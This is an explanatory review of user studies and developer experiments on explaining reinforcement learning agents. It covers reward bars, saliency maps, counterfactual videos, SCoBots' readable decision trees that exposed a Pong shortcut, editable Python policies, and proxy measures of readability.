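*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward decomposition, in which an agent computes a separate Q-value for each type of reward and adds them up. The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None of them studied computer science or had taken an AI course, but 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

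Anderson and colleagues built a simple strategy game for the study. On each map, the agent had to attack an object in one of four quadrants. It gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points if it or its allies suffered damage. Participants saw one of four displays:

- Control: the map, the agent's actions and the score
- Saliency: the same, plus heat maps showing which properties of the objects affected each Q-value
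- Rewards: the control display, plus a bar for each of six reward types for every action
- Everything: the heat maps and the bars

At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack. They saw the agent's choice and the explanation only after predicting, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions, giving 25% for each of four basic concepts, with small adjustments for extra insights and errors.

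The group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = 0.005). Groups that saw only one type of explanation did not do significantly better than the control. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012), but the effect of saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

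Part of the benefit of the bars may come from how the answers were scored. One of the four basic concepts was that the agent tries to maximize its score, and the tutorial had introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this concept, 36 had seen the bars.

The bars also helped some people notice a fault in the agent. It predicted heavy penalties for harming its allies, even when it was attacking an enemy and would never choose to attack an ally. It had learned with SARSA, an algorithm whose Q-values include the effects of the occasional random moves an agent makes in training. Those moves sometimes hit allies, but they stopped when training ended, so the predicted penalties were too high. Only eight participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen the bars.

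The explanations did not generally help people predict the agent's actions. Participants' accuracy varied widely between decisions and did not appear to improve with practice. At two decisions where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing. At three other decisions, the control group was the most accurate and the group with both explanations was the least accurate. One participant in the control group correctly predicted an attack on the enemy with the lowest health, while some participants with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

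The study covered one agent in one very simple game, with only 14 decisions. Anderson and colleagues also assigned the displays to whole sessions rather than to individuals, so anything unusual about a session could have affected many people in the same group.

### Judging an agent's priorities

Later studies of reward bars gave people an easier task, identifying an agent's top priority. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 127 people for a driving simulator and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers trained agents with different priorities, such as driving fast or staying in the right-hand lane, and asked participants to compare the rewards in pairs.

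Half the groups saw reward bars with still images, and the others saw short videos without bars. The moments shown were either a random sample or a summary of the most important ones, where the choice of action strongly affected the Q-value. The bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments. The summaries helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding them to the bars brought no significant overall improvement.

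Combining bars with important moments did seem to help when two priorities were close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw the combination judged its preferences correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars and random moments, 26% for videos of important moments and 18% for videos of random ones.

These results show that people can read reward bars, but Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the question too well. To tell whether an agent prefers speed or changing lanes, a person only has to compare two bars. People can also answer correctly even if the bars' predictions are wrong. These agents learned each part of the Q-value separately, as HRA does, so the parts may assume different future actions.

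Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, paired the bars with videos of what would have happened if the driving agent had taken its second-best action. In their first study, each of 115 people saw one type of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct judgements | Satisfaction (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 31% | 5.4 |
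| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 4.9 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 |
| Reward bars and videos of both outcomes | 64% | 5.29 |

(Amitai and colleagues count 42% as better than guessing, so participants presumably had more than two answers to choose from.)

The bars and videos worked much better together than separately. One likely reason is that the bars show what the agent expects to gain and the videos show what it would do. A second study, in which 49 people saw all three of the fuller explanations, gave almost the same accuracy.

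### What nobody seems to have tested

There appear to be no user studies of SDRL's plans, Moore machine networks or the stored patterns in i-DQN. Lin and colleagues left user studies of ESP explanations to future work. The results for reward bars may carry over to ESP models with a few features, since both show how named predictions contribute to a choice. Those results are a poor guide to the 131-feature agent, because six bars with heat maps already overwhelmed some of Anderson's participants.

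The closest evidence on state machines concerns teams of agents. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people saw diagrams of each agent's states and most likely sequence of tasks. They also saw a new kind of summary showing how the agents worked together. They answered questions about coordination better with the summary but only slightly preferred it to the diagrams, possibly because the diagrams looked like familiar flowcharts. A diagram might work better for a single agent, since there would be no coordination to show.

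For predictions over time, the closest evidence comes from Towers and colleagues. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as soon as possible. One hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from four types of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
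|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

The expected rewards mainly helped people identify the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which they did 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the sign. For the other three goals, accuracy was close to chance. The explanation showed the size and timing of each reward but not what the reward was for. Reward bars and ESP charts do show this.

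### Liking an explanation

The two tables above show that people's ratings of an explanation are a poor measure of what they learned from it. The drivers' video summaries had the lowest accuracy and the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the second driving study, 53% of participants ranked the combination of bars and videos last, and one of them called it too confusing, even though participants gave the most correct answers with it. In Ms. Pac-Man, people thought they understood the sentence about the next action almost as well as the training video, but with the sentence they were right about half as often.

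Explanations can also help people without satisfying them. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) explained agents' actions by showing altered game images in which the agents would have acted differently. The images helped participants understand the agents' strategies, but participants were not satisfied with the images, and some complained of visual flaws.

People can be satisfied with an explanation that contains nothing useful. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with placebo explanations, in a task about Social Security decisions. People said they were satisfied with the placebos, and satisfaction was only weakly related to test scores. A high rating may still matter if it makes people willing to use an explanation, but it can't replace a test of what they understood.

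### Finding and repairing faults

Most of the evidence that readable agents help with faults comes from the agents' own developers. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoBots, agents that choose actions using human-defined concepts. A detector lists the objects on the screen, and fixed formulas compute relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to act on these concepts, and VIPER then turns it into a decision tree.

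By reading the tree for Pong, Delfosse and colleagues discovered that the agent chose its moves based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This shortcut, which Blüml and colleagues later described, works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball. In recorded play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%.

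To check this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of ordinary deep agents, although their saliency maps had suggested a sensible strategy. Hiding an object could confuse an agent for other reasons, so the researchers also used the version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving.

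Removing the opponent from the list of objects and training again fixed the fault. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. In the normal game, it scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 before, so the score alone would not have revealed the fault or the repair.

Delfosse and colleagues guided the agents in other games too, by removing concepts they considered unimportant and sometimes by adding rewards. The scores are averages over three training runs:

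| Game | SCoBots, unguided | SCoBots, guided | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

In Kangaroo, the unguided agent stayed on the bottom floor punching monkeys instead of climbing to rescue the young kangaroo. An extra reward for moving towards it led the agent to complete the level. In Skiing, the first extra reward, based on the distance to the flags, taught the agent to stop between them, so Delfosse and colleagues had to add a reward for speed. In Boxing and Tennis, guidance lowered the score.

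Pong is the best case for readability, because the tree gave researchers reason to suspect a fault that didn't show in the saliency maps or the score. They still needed altered games to confirm it. The Kangaroo and Skiing faults are easy to see by watching the agent play, and a developer could give the same extra rewards to a black-box agent.

A readable policy can also let people fix an agent without retraining it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, turned neural agents into short Python programs. Their Pong program used the opponent's height in one of its six tests. After they replaced it with the ball's height, the program played equally well in the normal game and no longer did worse when the opponent stopped moving. In Seaquest, they added one line that sends the submarine up when a diver is present.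 The share of games in which the program rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

In all these repairs, experts examined agents they had built themselves. Results for other people are mixed. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), altered game images significantly improved people's ability to identify a flawed agent. *ACTER* (2024) found no such benefit for car crashes in a driving simulator. People who had been shown which earlier action to change and what to do instead found the right correction for new crashes in 42.59% of cases, compared with 42.22% for people shown only which action to change. Both studies used post hoc explanations, so they don't show whether a newcomer could have found the Pong fault in the tree.

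### Knowing when to trust an agent

Trusting an agent more is only better if the agent is reliable. The saliency maps for Pong could have raised people's trust in an agent that was about to fail. To measure whether people trust an agent appropriately, a study could let them overrule it and count how often they reject its bad decisions and accept its good ones. Anderson, Septon, Amitai, Towers and their colleagues did not do this.

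Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy for trust, defined as being able to check that the agent acts correctly for the right reasons. The Python programs got the highest ratings. But Kohler and colleagues collected only opinions and did not test whether the practitioners could tell a sound program from a faulty one.

Towers and colleagues also measured whether people know when they have understood an explanation. With the training videos, more confident answers were generally more accurate. With the sentence about the next action, people who felt very confident were right only 20.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. An explanation like this could make someone sure of a wrong idea about the agent's goal.

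### Measuring readability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers look for measurements that need no participants. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) use the time a computer takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of working through a decision by hand, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

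Both depend heavily on how someone writes the program. In the 2024 experiments, decision trees averaged 236 microseconds per decision when run through a standard software library and 79 as plain Python. Kohler and colleagues therefore rewrite every policy as simple Python, with each operation spelled out, before measuring it.

They trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural agents, including linear formulas, decision trees and small neural networks. Trees were easier to read than networks when measured by time, because a decision uses only one path through a tree, but networks could be easier when measured by size. The best compromise between readability and reward was a network for Lunar Lander and a tree for Pong. None of the small policies solved Seaquest, where the input had 180 numbers.

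Kohler and colleagues argue that their measurements agree with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations. But those studies were about models that classify data rather than agents that act over time, and the new experiments had no human participants.

Neither measurement can detect what a program means to its reader. One of their policies for Mountain Car calculates a score for each action from the car's position x and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest:

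Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575

Do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63

Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at x = −0.5, a velocity of −0.02 gives scores of about 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes the car left. A velocity of 0.02 gives about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes the car right. The policy pushes the car the way it is already moving, which builds up speed. That description explains the policy much better than the formulas do, but a person has to work it out, which is harder because the published program identifies position and velocity only by number. Adding the names would barely change the program's size or running time.

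The measurements would also not reveal the fault in Pong. The repaired program reads the height of the ball instead of the opponent's paddle but is otherwise identical to the faulty one, so the two are almost exactly the same size and should take the same time to run.
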